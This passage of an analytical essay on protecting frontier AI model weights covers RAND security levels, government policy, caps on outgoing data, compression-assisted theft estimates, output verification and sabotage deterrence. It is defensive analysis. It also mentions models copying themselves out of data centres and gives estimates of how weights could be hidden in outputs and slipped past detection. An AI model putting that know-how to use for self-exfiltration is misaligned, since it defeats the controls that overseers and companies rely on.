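The costs of strong protection may fall with practice. Brundage gives the example of single sign-on, which made work safer and easier by letting people reach many services through one login. How far weight security can improve in the same way is unknown, and Brundage thinks the best way to find out is to run more pilots and publish the results. Governments have shared security costs before. Countries with advanced controls on nuclear weapons have helped others secure their stockpiles, because almost nobody benefits when a weapon is stolen.

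*AI Security Priorities* recommends spending public money more directly. Governments could pay part of the cost, build secure data centres for companies to share, or promise to buy from companies that reach a verified security level. The US Department of Energy already runs national laboratories that guard nuclear material, but its early partnerships with AI companies have focused on scientific research. Thiergart suggests rewards that need less public spending, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations for companies that reach a high security level.

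*AI Security Priorities* ranks such partnerships sixth in importance, but not among its ten most cost-effective priorities. Its measure of cost includes the difficulty of coordinating many organisations, which may explain the difference.

Governments could also require every company to meet the same minimum security standard, so that none loses ground to the others by complying. This works only among companies bound by the rule. If all American companies slowed by 10%, they would keep their positions relative to one another but lose time to Chinese competitors. A common rule would therefore answer the objection about commercial rivalry, but not the doomers' worry about a race between countries.

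The SL5 Task Force tries to avoid slowing companies down until full protection is necessary. Buildings, hardware orders and new chip features take years, so it wants companies to start on those now and to be able to switch on full protection within six months of deciding to. A company that followed this plan would pay for construction early but work as usual until it switched on full protection.

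The weak point is timing, because a company that waits until tests show that a model is dangerous might leave it exposed for up to six months, and a copy stolen during that time can't be recovered. To avoid this, the company has to decide before it has clear evidence of the danger. Having the option also doesn't change the incentives, since a company with a three-month lead will still have a commercial reason to wait when it has to decide.

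### What governments require and fund

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity protection for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signatories must specify which attackers their security should stop, and the list must include insiders, outside attackers not working for a state, and any other attackers they expect. The code does not name states, so a company has to include them only if it expects them to attack, which is largely its own judgement.

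California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. Outsiders include foreign intelligence services, so the wording covers theft by states. However, the law does not set a level of protection, and a company could describe measures that would stop criminals and little more.

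The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, deals mainly with what models themselves might do rather than with the theft of their weights. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The controls are meant to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them from hacking into other systems. The long extracts from the accord in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) do not mention stolen weights or attacks by states.

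In early December the companies agreed dates for these commitments, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee carry out a first compliance review by the same date. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord morally binding, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

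The accord could still improve weight security indirectly. The draft SL5 standard notes that defences against a model that tries to copy itself out of a data centre overlap substantially with defences against states. A company that cuts its models off from outside systems may also close some of a thief's routes. But the company could meet the accord's terms without doing anything about bribed staff, compromised suppliers or burglary.

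An executive order of 2 June 2026 aims to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The order led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. On 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework, its text was still secret, so outsiders could not check which attackers it was designed to stop.

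Press reports about the framework show how security can slow a company down. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), submitted models reportedly stay in high-security environments during a 30-day review, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employee access. A company that relies on its newest model for its own research could therefore lose some use of it for a month. That would be a substantial loss for a company with a three-month lead, although its staff could keep using older models.

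The June order, in the text published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), also refers to federal grants for people developing advanced AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities. Such tools might help a company find a flaw before a thief does, but the grants would not pay for the isolated buildings, vetted staff and specialised hardware that SL5 requires.

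## The case that weights can be kept inside the data centre

A thief who breaks into an AI company's network still has to get the weights out. People who think weights can be protected expect to stop the thief at this step, because the weights file is unusually large and hardly anyone needs to read it. A company can therefore keep the file in a few places, connect those places to the outside world through low-bandwidth links, and control what crosses the links.

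### A large file that hardly anyone needs to read

People can use a model without having its weights. Someone who asks a chatbot a question sends text to a server, which runs the model and sends text back. Brundage points out that almost all uses of AI work like this, including use by researchers at AI companies. Customers can sometimes train a company's model further without receiving its weights. Badly designed interfaces have let outsiders extract parts of models, but Brundage thinks engineers can solve that problem.

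RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than the other ingredients of a model. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, and many employees need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so a developer doesn't have exclusive control of it. The developer uses its weights constantly, but most uses don't require anyone to read the whole file.

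Under RAND's SL3 measures, the company keeps its weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, perhaps with one copy for training, another for research and another for customers, and researchers can't make their own copies. Not even authorised users can read a copy directly. Customers send text and receive tokens. Researchers who want to train the model further can call two functions, one that passes inputs forward through the model and one that passes corrections back, neither of which returns the weights. For more flexible work, a researcher can run any code on a secure machine that limits how much data comes out. The most flexible option is a room with an isolated network, where engineers can do what they like with the weights but can't bring devices in or out. RAND considers this option promising but expensive and hard to scale.

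RAND suggests limiting access to the secure machines to 100 people and to the isolated room to 50. Only 20 people would be able to copy the full weights, and several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each copy. Some of RAND's interviewees insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it cuts access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Restricted interfaces ease this conflict by letting more people work with a model while few of them can copy it.

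Many current tools, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), give their users full access to the weights. A company that adopted the SL3 rules would have to rebuild these tools to work through the interfaces, or move the work that needs them into the isolated room.

Brundage describes a stricter version, in which hardware and software at both ends of every cable let through only approved kinds of queries and responses, up to a set volume each day. Anything else triggers a careful review. Brundage admits building this would not be trivial, but has not seen an argument that it is impossible.

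### Root keys and nuclear weapons

Brundage compares weights with the root keys that certificate authorities use to vouch for websites. Billions of people rely on these keys to send email and shop online, and the authorities routinely keep them safe.

Their size makes model weights easier to guard than root keys. A root key is typically 4,096 bits or fewer, while a one-terabyte model is about two billion times larger. A limit on outgoing data can't protect a key, because even a connection of one megabit per second would carry it out in four thousandths of a second.

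Constant use makes model weights harder to guard. A certificate authority can keep its root key offline and take it out occasionally to sign certificates for lesser keys, which are used day to day. Model weights have no such substitute, because every token a model produces requires a calculation with them. The nearest equivalent would be for a company to keep its best model for internal use and sell access to a weaker one.

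Keys in daily use have a worse security record than root keys. RAND cites the Storm-0558 attack, in which intruders obtained a Microsoft key, used it to forge the digital tokens that show a user has logged in, and got into accounts at dozens of organisations. Attackers have also used stolen Microsoft code-signing keys, which are meant to show that software is genuine, to sign hundreds of malicious programs. Microsoft has far more security staff than most AI companies, so these cases suggest that even a capable owner can't easily protect a secret it uses all day. They don't show how hard it is to steal a much larger secret, such as model weights.

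Many organisations protect their working keys with a hardware security module, a device that signs messages on request but is designed never to release the key. These working keys are a better comparison for model weights than the root key, because the owner can use them constantly without anyone reading them. RAND recommends developing similar devices for AI models, but lists them among the things companies still need before they can serve customers at SL5.

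Brundage's other comparison is with nuclear weapons. Many people would like to destroy San Francisco or New York, but none has stolen a nuclear weapon and done it. There have been close calls, including one as the Soviet Union collapsed, but security is good enough that a country that wants a bomb does better to build its own. Brundage anticipates the objection that these weapons are easy to guard because nobody uses them, and replies that planners must be sure the weapons will work when needed, and that states have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years keeping them both safe and available.

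This answers only part of the objection. A missile can stay ready for decades without anything leaving its silo, but a model is useful only if its answers keep leaving the data centre. The owner would also notice a missing warhead sooner than a copied file. In that respect weights are more like nuclear bomb designs, which Soviet spies obtained from the United States in the 1940s. But a spy can memorise or write down the important parts of a bomb design, whereas writing down a trillion weights at one per second would take about 32,000 years.

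Neither comparison involves a secret that is both very large and in constant use. The optimists' case therefore depends mainly on whether a company can use the file's size to prevent theft while still sending useful answers out of the data centre.

### How a limit on outgoing data works

The time needed to copy a file over a network is the file's size divided by the connection speed. One terabyte is eight trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes about 13 minutes, and no security team could be expected to react in time. At one megabit per second, it takes about 93 days, which gives the defenders time to notice the intruder and cut the connection.

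A company can set such a limit in software, but an intruder who takes control of the machine may be able to change it. RAND's SL4 therefore requires a limit in hardware, such as a cable that can't carry data above a certain rate. The limit applies to all connections together, because ten sites capped at one megabit per second each would have ten megabits per second between them. Thiergart and colleagues explain in the draft SL5 standard that a hardware cap works even if nobody detects the theft.

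RAND suggests caps much tighter than one megabit per second. For the secure machines on which researchers run their own code, it gives the example of limiting yearly output to less than 1% of the size of the weights. For all connections at SL4, its example is 5% a year, although it says setting the figure accurately will take more research. For a one-terabyte model, 5% a year is 50 gigabytes, or an average of about 13 kilobits per second. At that rate, copying out all the weights would take 20 years.

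However, a thief needs less than the full file. Models still perform decently with four bits per weight, and RAND warns that part of a model might be enough for dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, and preferably smaller still. The table gives times for a one-terabyte file and for a tenth of it. The last column assumes two bytes per token.

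| Limit on outgoing data | Most that can leave in a day | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 100 gigabytes | Tokens a day within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 108 terabytes | 13 minutes | 80 seconds | 54 trillion |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.1 terabytes | 22 hours | 2 hours | 540 billion |
| 1 megabit per second | 10.8 gigabytes | 93 days | 9 days | 5.4 billion |
| 13 kilobits per second (5% of 1 terabyte a year) | 137 megabytes | 20 years | 2 years | 68 million |

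RAND's illustrative limits are not all consistent. It suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to copy a one-terabyte file of weights. But 50 researchers using their full quotas could copy 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the file, whereas RAND's example limit for total output is less than 1%. A company that used these quotas would also need a much lower shared limit.

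### Why caps suit internal models better than mass services

A cap has to leave room for the model's answers. Two bytes can distinguish about 65,000 tokens, roughly enough for a model's vocabulary, so a company that sends answers in compact form needs about two bytes per token. Ordinary text takes about twice as much.

A service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out two terabytes, so any cap loose enough for its answers would let a one-terabyte model out in half a day. A model that only the company's own staff use might produce a billion tokens a day, or two gigabytes. Under a cap that just fits those answers, a file of the same size would take 500 days to leave. RAND advises assuming that the file is ten times smaller, which would cut the time to 50 days for the internal model and a little over an hour for the mass service.

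Even the internal model exceeds RAND's example for SL4. Its two gigabytes a day add up to 730 gigabytes a year, while 5% of a one-terabyte file is 50 gigabytes. To stay within 5%, a model of that size could produce no more than about 68 million tokens a day for use outside the protected area. A company whose model produces more than that would have to accept a looser cap or find ways to send out less.

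This may help explain what RAND calls a "heated debate" among its interviewees about limits on output. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate use, while others argued that they don't work and would severely harm it. RAND doesn't report what kind of system each expert had in mind, but the first opinion is much more plausible for a research model with a few hundred users, and the second for a chatbot with hundreds of millions.

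Thiergart and colleagues designed the SL5 standard for internal use, on an isolated network without public services. A hardware cap limits how much data can leave each weight enclave. They say this works only if the model is substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the company needs other controls. They give no figure for the cap, which depends on the size of the model and the attackers the company expects, and they list the right threshold as an open question.

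The draft also suggests ways to meet the condition. A company can put systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. It can remove the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If a model writes nine tokens of reasoning for every token of answer, this cuts the output by 90%. The enclave can also combine results before sending them out, or send only the plan for an experiment to weaker models outside, which then run it.

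These measures restrict staff, who would have to work inside the enclave to read the model's reasoning, for example to check how it reached a conclusion. Internal use could also grow. A company that automated much of its research might run thousands of copies of its best model, and their combined output could approach that of a public service. The condition might then fail even without outside customers, unless most of the traffic stayed within the enclave.

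Companies that serve models to the public can still reduce the data they send out. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Greenblatt proposed in 2024 that companies should limit uploads from their servers to what customers need, and compress the model's answers so that the limit can be lower. This slows theft, but it can't change the basic ratio of output to model size for a service whose daily answers contain as much data as the model's weights.

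At least one company has limited outbound traffic to protect a commercial model. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, alongside its model Claude Opus 4. Its policy requires such protections when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, or when the company hasn't yet established that the model is far enough below them. In a report on the measures, Anthropic lists controls on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval, and controls on the software that employees' devices can run. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the company limited outbound traffic to prevent anyone from stealing the complete weights.

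Anthropic's example shows that a company can place some limit on outgoing data while running a public service. It is weaker evidence about stopping states, because Anthropic aimed these security measures at non-state attackers.

### How much compression shortens a theft

RAND advises assuming a smaller file, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tests how much smaller it could be. The researchers compressed two small open models from the Qwen2 family, then trained them further to repair the damage. They measured the result with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which random guessing scores about 25%.

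The researchers cut the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, from 16 bits per weight to slightly more than one, which they describe as 16-fold compression. Its score fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The model with seven billion parameters lost much more. Its score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at three bits per weight, and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits.

The researchers gave the larger model only a twentieth as much repair training, so this result doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. They suspect that larger models are easier to compress. When they compressed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 160-fold, to a tenth of a bit per weight, the weights stayed numerically close to the originals. But they didn't fully test whether that model still worked, and they tested nothing close to the size of a frontier model.

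If the result for the smallest model held at the frontier, a trillion weights at 1.15 bits each would take up 144 gigabytes. Under the cap of two gigabytes a day, just enough for an internal model's output, stealing them would take 72 days, compared with 500 for the one-terabyte file. For the service that sends out two terabytes a day, the time would fall from half a day to less than two hours.

The researchers also estimated how long a theft from a public service might take. Their imaginary target resembles GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. They assume that the attacker has already reached the unencrypted weights but has to send them out within ordinary answers to customer accounts under its control. Their formula is

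days needed = (file size × fraction left after compression) / (daily data per account × number of accounts × fraction of that data the attacker can use)

In this scenario, the attacker can have up to 200,000 accounts and up to a tenth of the data, and the file shrinks to 1/32 of its size. The company has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day.

If customers receive only text, about ten pages a day each, the upper limits would let the attacker take out 600 megabytes a day. Stealing the full file would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, while the compressed file would take about 188 days. Compression also raises the chance of finishing before the company notices from about 0.25% to 83%. If each customer also receives one image a day, compression cuts the time from about 118 days to less than four, which fits the study's headline finding that compression could cut a theft from months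 to days.

These results depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. With a 1% daily chance of detection, the attacker's chance of completing the 188-day theft falls from 83% to 15%. The researchers admit that the detection rate varies greatly with the situation, and that they did not model how greater activity might make an attacker easier to notice. They also ignored the computing that compression would require on the victim's machines. Compressing the weights 32-fold goes beyond the level at which even their smallest model kept nearly all its ability.

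The comparison between text and images is more useful for a defender because it doesn't depend on the detection rate. In the estimate, a customer who receives text and one image takes about 50 times as much data as one who receives only text. The researchers suggest separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from those that produce images or speech. The company could then tightly cap the data leaving the language model's servers while the other servers continued to send images.

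The researchers also tried to make weights harder to compress by training a model to have fewer patterns in its weights, but this made compression only 3 to 10% harder. A hidden watermark was less demanding and worked better. It records when and where a copy was made, and adding it to one layer of a model takes about a tenth of a second. It remained readable after further training, but the researchers didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A watermark can't keep weights in the data centre, but it could help a company find out which site stolen weights came from.

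### Checking that answers are genuine

A cap limits the volume of data that leaves, but not its contents. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a way to limit how much of a model's output can be anything other than genuine answers.

The method relies on a model's output being largely reproducible. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server chooses among them using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the company records the seed, the question and the answer, a second server can later repeat the calculation and check whether it gets the same tokens. The second server checks only a random sample, so the company doesn't have to repeat all its work.

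Repeating a calculation on an honest server doesn't always give the same answer. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so small differences in the order of operations can change a close choice between two tokens. In the experiments, this left the next token uncertain about 2% of the time. The checking software therefore estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce each token, and flags the unlikely ones. Because an honest server could have produced a different token in so few places, an answer that passes can carry very little hidden information.

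Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, using 500 questions from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, they calculated that the check would limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information in the output, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days with the check, compared with about a day without it. The 0.5% is an upper limit for the traffic they tested, and they expect real leaks to be smaller.

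The check takes fairly little compute. A server generates an answer one token at a time, but it can check a finished answer all at once, which uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently. The check also reveals faults in the company's software, so the company might have reason to run it even if it weren't worried about theft.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Rinberg and colleagues let the attacker control the server that runs the model and choose the questions, but they assume that the checking server is not compromised. They also assume that nobody can tamper with the logs or predict which answers the company will check, and that every outgoing message belongs to a recorded question. Finally, they assume that the attacker has no other way to get data out, such as physical theft or indirect signals like the timing of messages.

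The honest checking server may be the hardest of these to guarantee, because an intruder who controls one part of a company's system may well reach another. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the checks on separate hardware, perhaps almost entirely disconnected from the rest. This is practical because the checking server doesn't have to answer customers quickly. They say the method can't protect weights by itself, since it detects suspicious output and someone has to act on the warning. A company could hold answers back until they pass the checks, or slow down accounts that receive many flagged tokens.

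The experiments also did not test the check under the conditions of a large commercial service. The largest model tested has about 3% as many parameters as a trillion-parameter model. The experiments also used the standard method of generating text, while many companies now use a faster one called speculative decoding, and the check would need to be extended to cover it.

If the 0.5% limit holds at full scale, it would help mass services most, because a cap alone does little for them. A trillion tokens a day could hide at most 10 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte file would take 100 days to leave instead of half a day. The 144-gigabyte compressed file calculated above would take two weeks. For an internal model that produces a billion tokens a day, the limit would be 10 megabytes, and even the compressed file would take 39 years. Neither a cap nor a check would stop someone from carrying a drive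 out of the building, or a competitor from training its own model on the genuine answers.

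## The case for funding protection that can fail, and rival responses

A limit on outgoing data may stretch a theft from half a day to weeks, but a patient state may still finish it. Some people who take that risk seriously still want to fund the protection. Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, wrote that most attempts to secure systems as complex as advanced AI have failed, even when the stakes were high, but that the investment is worth making.

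Security that would not stop an OC5 operation can still stop weaker attackers. Ladish and Heim cite the hackers who tricked a few Twitter employees in 2020 and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Another group broke into the chipmaker Nvidia and stole some of its intellectual property. Teenagers probably carried out the first attack and possibly the second. Ladish and Heim think good security practices could have stopped both, or at least made them much more expensive.

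Imperfect security may also slow the strongest states down, make them risk rare hacking tools, and give defenders more chances to notice them.

### The dispute over security nihilism

Security specialists had a similar argument about phones in July 2021, when newspapers reported on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. The numbers allegedly belonged to targets of Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Some experts were resigned to such attacks because they thought no company could stop attackers with that much money. The cryptographer Matthew Green objected to this attitude in *A case against security nihilism* (2021).

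Green conceded that Apple probably couldn't close every route into an iPhone. In some Pegasus attacks, NSO could take over a phone by sending it a malicious message through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. But Green thought Apple could close that route by rewriting most of iMessage in a safer programming language. Apple could also monitor phones more closely for programs behaving strangely. This might not stop NSO, but it would make each attack more expensive.

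Green wanted to make mass hacking uneconomical, even if some hacking continued. NSO could attack thousands of phones because few of its exploits were discovered and it could afford to replace those that were. If exploits were more likely to be discovered and cost more to replace, perhaps only a handful of very rich governments could still hack phones, and they would do it sparingly. Green thought that would be better than letting any authoritarian government buy the service.

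A speaker on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever replied that no realistic amount of money would currently let a company fully match a state, but added that nobody on the programme was a security nihilist. Green could have agreed with both points, since a company can make hacking more expensive without matching a state.

Green's argument applies well to criminals, weaker states, and the routine operations that strong states run by the hundred and have to budget for, but less well to an OC5 operation. Making each attack ten times as expensive could destroy a business with thousands of targets, but might not discourage a state that has set aside $1 billion for one target. Green would accept a result in which only a few rich governments can break in, but that same result worries people who want to protect weights from China. Apple can also repair the flaw after an attack on a phone, whereas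 an AI company can't recall stolen weights.

Green also argued that Apple would improve its security only if people blamed it for each failure. Similarly, if customers and governments excuse AI companies on the grounds that states can't be stopped, the companies will have less reason to stop other attackers.

### When imperfect protection is worth its cost

Suppose protection costs *C*, a theft would cause a loss *L*, and the protection lowers the probability of theft by Δ*p*. The spending is worthwhile if

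Δ*p* × *L* > *C*

For example, if security lowers the chance of theft over two years from 40% to 30%, and a theft would do $100 billion of damage, the security is worth up to $10 billion over those two years, even though a 30% chance of theft remains. The cost of security (*C*) includes slower research, and the loss from theft (*L*) includes harm to people outside the company.

Those who think states will get the weights regardless of security dispute Δ*p*. If security lowers the probability by one percentage point instead of ten, it is worth only $1 billion. Others dispute *C* because they think protection slows research too much. They could accept the ten-point fall but put the cost of delay at $15 billion. Nobody has measured any of the three quantities for a frontier model, so the rule is mainly useful for identifying where people disagree.

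Protection against weaker attackers may be worth little if a strong state will probably succeed anyway. Suppose that state has a 90% chance of stealing the weights whatever the company does, while security cuts everyone else's combined chance from 20% to 5%. If the first theft does all the damage, only the chance of at least one theft matters. If the risks are independent, that chance falls only from 92% to 90.5%, and the protection is worth $1.5 billion.

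If the weaker attackers would do a separate $100 billion of damage, the same protection is worth $15 billion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a reason to expect separate damage. It argues that publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than states to make bioweapons. Even someone who has given up on stopping China therefore has a reason to pay for security against criminals and leakers.

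If a state's operation to steal weights costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a successful theft is *c*/*p*. Brundage's standard, that stealing weights should cost much more than recreating them, can therefore be met even if some attempts succeed. A $1 billion operation against a model that costs $3 billion to train is a bad bargain if it succeeds less than a third of the time. But the standard gets harder to meet as models get more expensive. For the same operation to be a bad bargain against a $10 billion model, its chance of success would have to be below 10%. Brundage expected in 2025 that a training run would soon cost more than the Stuxnet operation, if it didn't already.

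This comparison understates the temptation for a state that can't get enough chips to train its own model. Such a state could rationally pay more for the weights than they cost to produce. The comparison also leaves out the risk of losing hacking tools and the consequences of being caught, both of which make theft less attractive. Delay also reduces the thief's gain, because a newer model may have replaced the stolen one by the time the theft is finished.

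### When the thief takes another route

Partial security can be worth almost nothing against an attacker with many ways in. Suppose a company has ten weaknesses, and a state can try them all, with an independent 50% chance of success on each. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 99.9%. If the company fixes five of the weaknesses, the chance falls only to 96.9%. It falls to 50% after nine fixes and to zero after all ten.

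| Weaknesses fixed | Chance that a state which can try all the rest succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 96.9% |
| 8 | 75% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 0% |

If a theft would cause a loss of $100 billion, the first five repairs together are worth about $3 billion, while the last is worth $50 billion. A company that expects to run out of money or patience halfway might sensibly not start, at least if this state is its only concern. But a criminal gang that can use only two of the ten weaknesses has a 75% chance of success at first, and fixing those two reduces it to zero.

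Even against a state, the first repairs are nearly worthless only if the remaining routes are as cheap, fast and hard to detect as the ones the company has closed. A state that can no longer use stolen passwords may have to recruit an employee, which takes longer and might expose its agents. A company can also spend first on defences that block several routes together. For example, a limit on outgoing data restricts intruders trying to send the weights out over the network, whether they broke in with a stolen password or a zero-day.

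### Deterring rivals with the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues, who include a former chief executive of Google, call security that could withstand a superpower "implausible". They propose instead that the great powers rely on threats to sabotage each other's AI projects. Brundage mentions this kind of standoff as perhaps the best that doomers can hope for.

Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that thought a rival was about to get it first would fear domination if the rival controlled the AI, and disaster if the rival lost control. They expect such a state to attack the rival's project before it succeeded. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with spying, then secretly degrade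 a rival's training runs, then openly attack the cooling or power supply of its data centres, and finally bomb the data centres. They think states' AI projects are already vulnerable to such attacks, and that states should keep them vulnerable by agreeing not to fortify their data centres heavily.

In this strategy, weight security is mainly meant to keep models away from rogue actors. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend defences against well-resourced terrorist groups and ideological insiders, which is roughly the aim of RAND's SL3. They say that more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that removing them would drive talent abroad. Their recommendations include stricter background checks, government intelligence on hackers' methods, and an international ban on publishing the weights of models with expert-level skill in virology. They also suggest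 that companies could publicly claim to have put hidden back doors in their weights, whether or not they have, to make thieves wary of using stolen weights.

The main objection is that the threats may not work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and partly out of sight, so a rival may never find a clear moment to act. The threat may also not be credible. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Even a successful attack might delay the project only until its owner rebuilt the data centre.

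Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether even a credible threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. If sabotage has a 90% chance of success, continuing still gives the state a 10% chance of keeping its project, so it should continue unless it also fears retaliation or a wider war.

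Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that threats can be useful without stopping a project. States could direct them at the riskiest methods, especially fully automated AI research, to give rivals a reason to choose safer ones. A rival that continued anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines don't have to be precise, since the United States has kept its threat of nuclear retaliation vague and nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack. That example is at most one success for vague threats, and the absence of an attack may have other explanations.

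*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the further difficulty that sabotage deterrence can work only if the important decision-makers believe in it, so it won't deter a government that hasn't understood the threat.

Very strong weight security also looks dangerous under sabotage deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and could stay competitive by doing so. In a comment under their essay, a defender of MAIM calls such a theft arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development. If so, a higher risk of war would offset part of the benefit of keeping the weights safe.

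That is a serious drawback if the prediction is right, but it applies to some defences more than others. A limit on outgoing data keeps the weights inside without protecting the cooling system or the power lines, so a rival could still disrupt the project. Isolated networks and vetted staff obstruct thieves, saboteurs and spies. A government that wanted to protect its weights without alarming its rivals could concentrate on defences like the data limit, which only prevent theft, and allow inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a data centre and report whether it obeyed an agreement, without revealing its secrets.

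Some RAND researchers prefer to reduce the danger without threatening to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would discourage conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. These approaches are easier to combine with strong weight security because they don't depend on each side staying vulnerable.

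### Holding back until laboratories are secure

Another response to weak security is to stop building models whose theft would be disastrous. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the United States shouldn't let its companies push the frontier until they can resist state hackers. American companies often say they must move fast to stay ahead of China. Harjas replies that the theft of a model with superhuman AI research abilities would wipe out their lead just when they needed the time to make their systems safe.

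Harjas cites a break-in at OpenAI in July as evidence of weak security. The security startup Hacktron took control of two employees' accounts, which suggests that a state could also get into the company's systems. It doesn't show that a state could copy the weights.

The difficulty is how long the companies would have to wait. *AI Security Priorities* puts SL5 at least five years away, and Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States when they wrote. If American companies stopped for five years and Chinese companies continued at their own pace, China would take the lead after roughly six months. If American companies also continued and China stole every model, the two countries would be about level, which is better than falling behind for someone concerned only with the American position. Harjas's proposal therefore makes most sense if the pause is short or part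 of an agreement that includes China, or to someone who values slower progress in itself.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Amodei had already called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and the second essay proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei had also disclosed a delay in training. A company can evidently accept some delay while its rivals continue, but a national halt lasting years would be a much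 larger step.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that countries would keep an agreement to stop when models became dangerous. Armed forces want many of the dangerous abilities that would trigger the halt, and neither side could check whether the other was complying. This is a strong objection to relying on a voluntary treaty. It has less force against a country that decides to finish its own security work before training its next model, because that decision doesn't depend on trusting anyone, though the country would still lose time.

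A weaker version of the proposal makes security a condition for going faster. *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, a reply to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, opposes a faster American push towards superintelligence and lists better security among the things that would have to come first. Otherwise, American spending would speed up the country's rival as well.

### A government-led project

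Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in 2024, did more than most writing to connect weak laboratory security with national power. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive military and economic advantage, and that China is still a serious competitor. The series urges American laboratories to lock down their secrets and predicts that the government will eventually take charge of building superintelligence.

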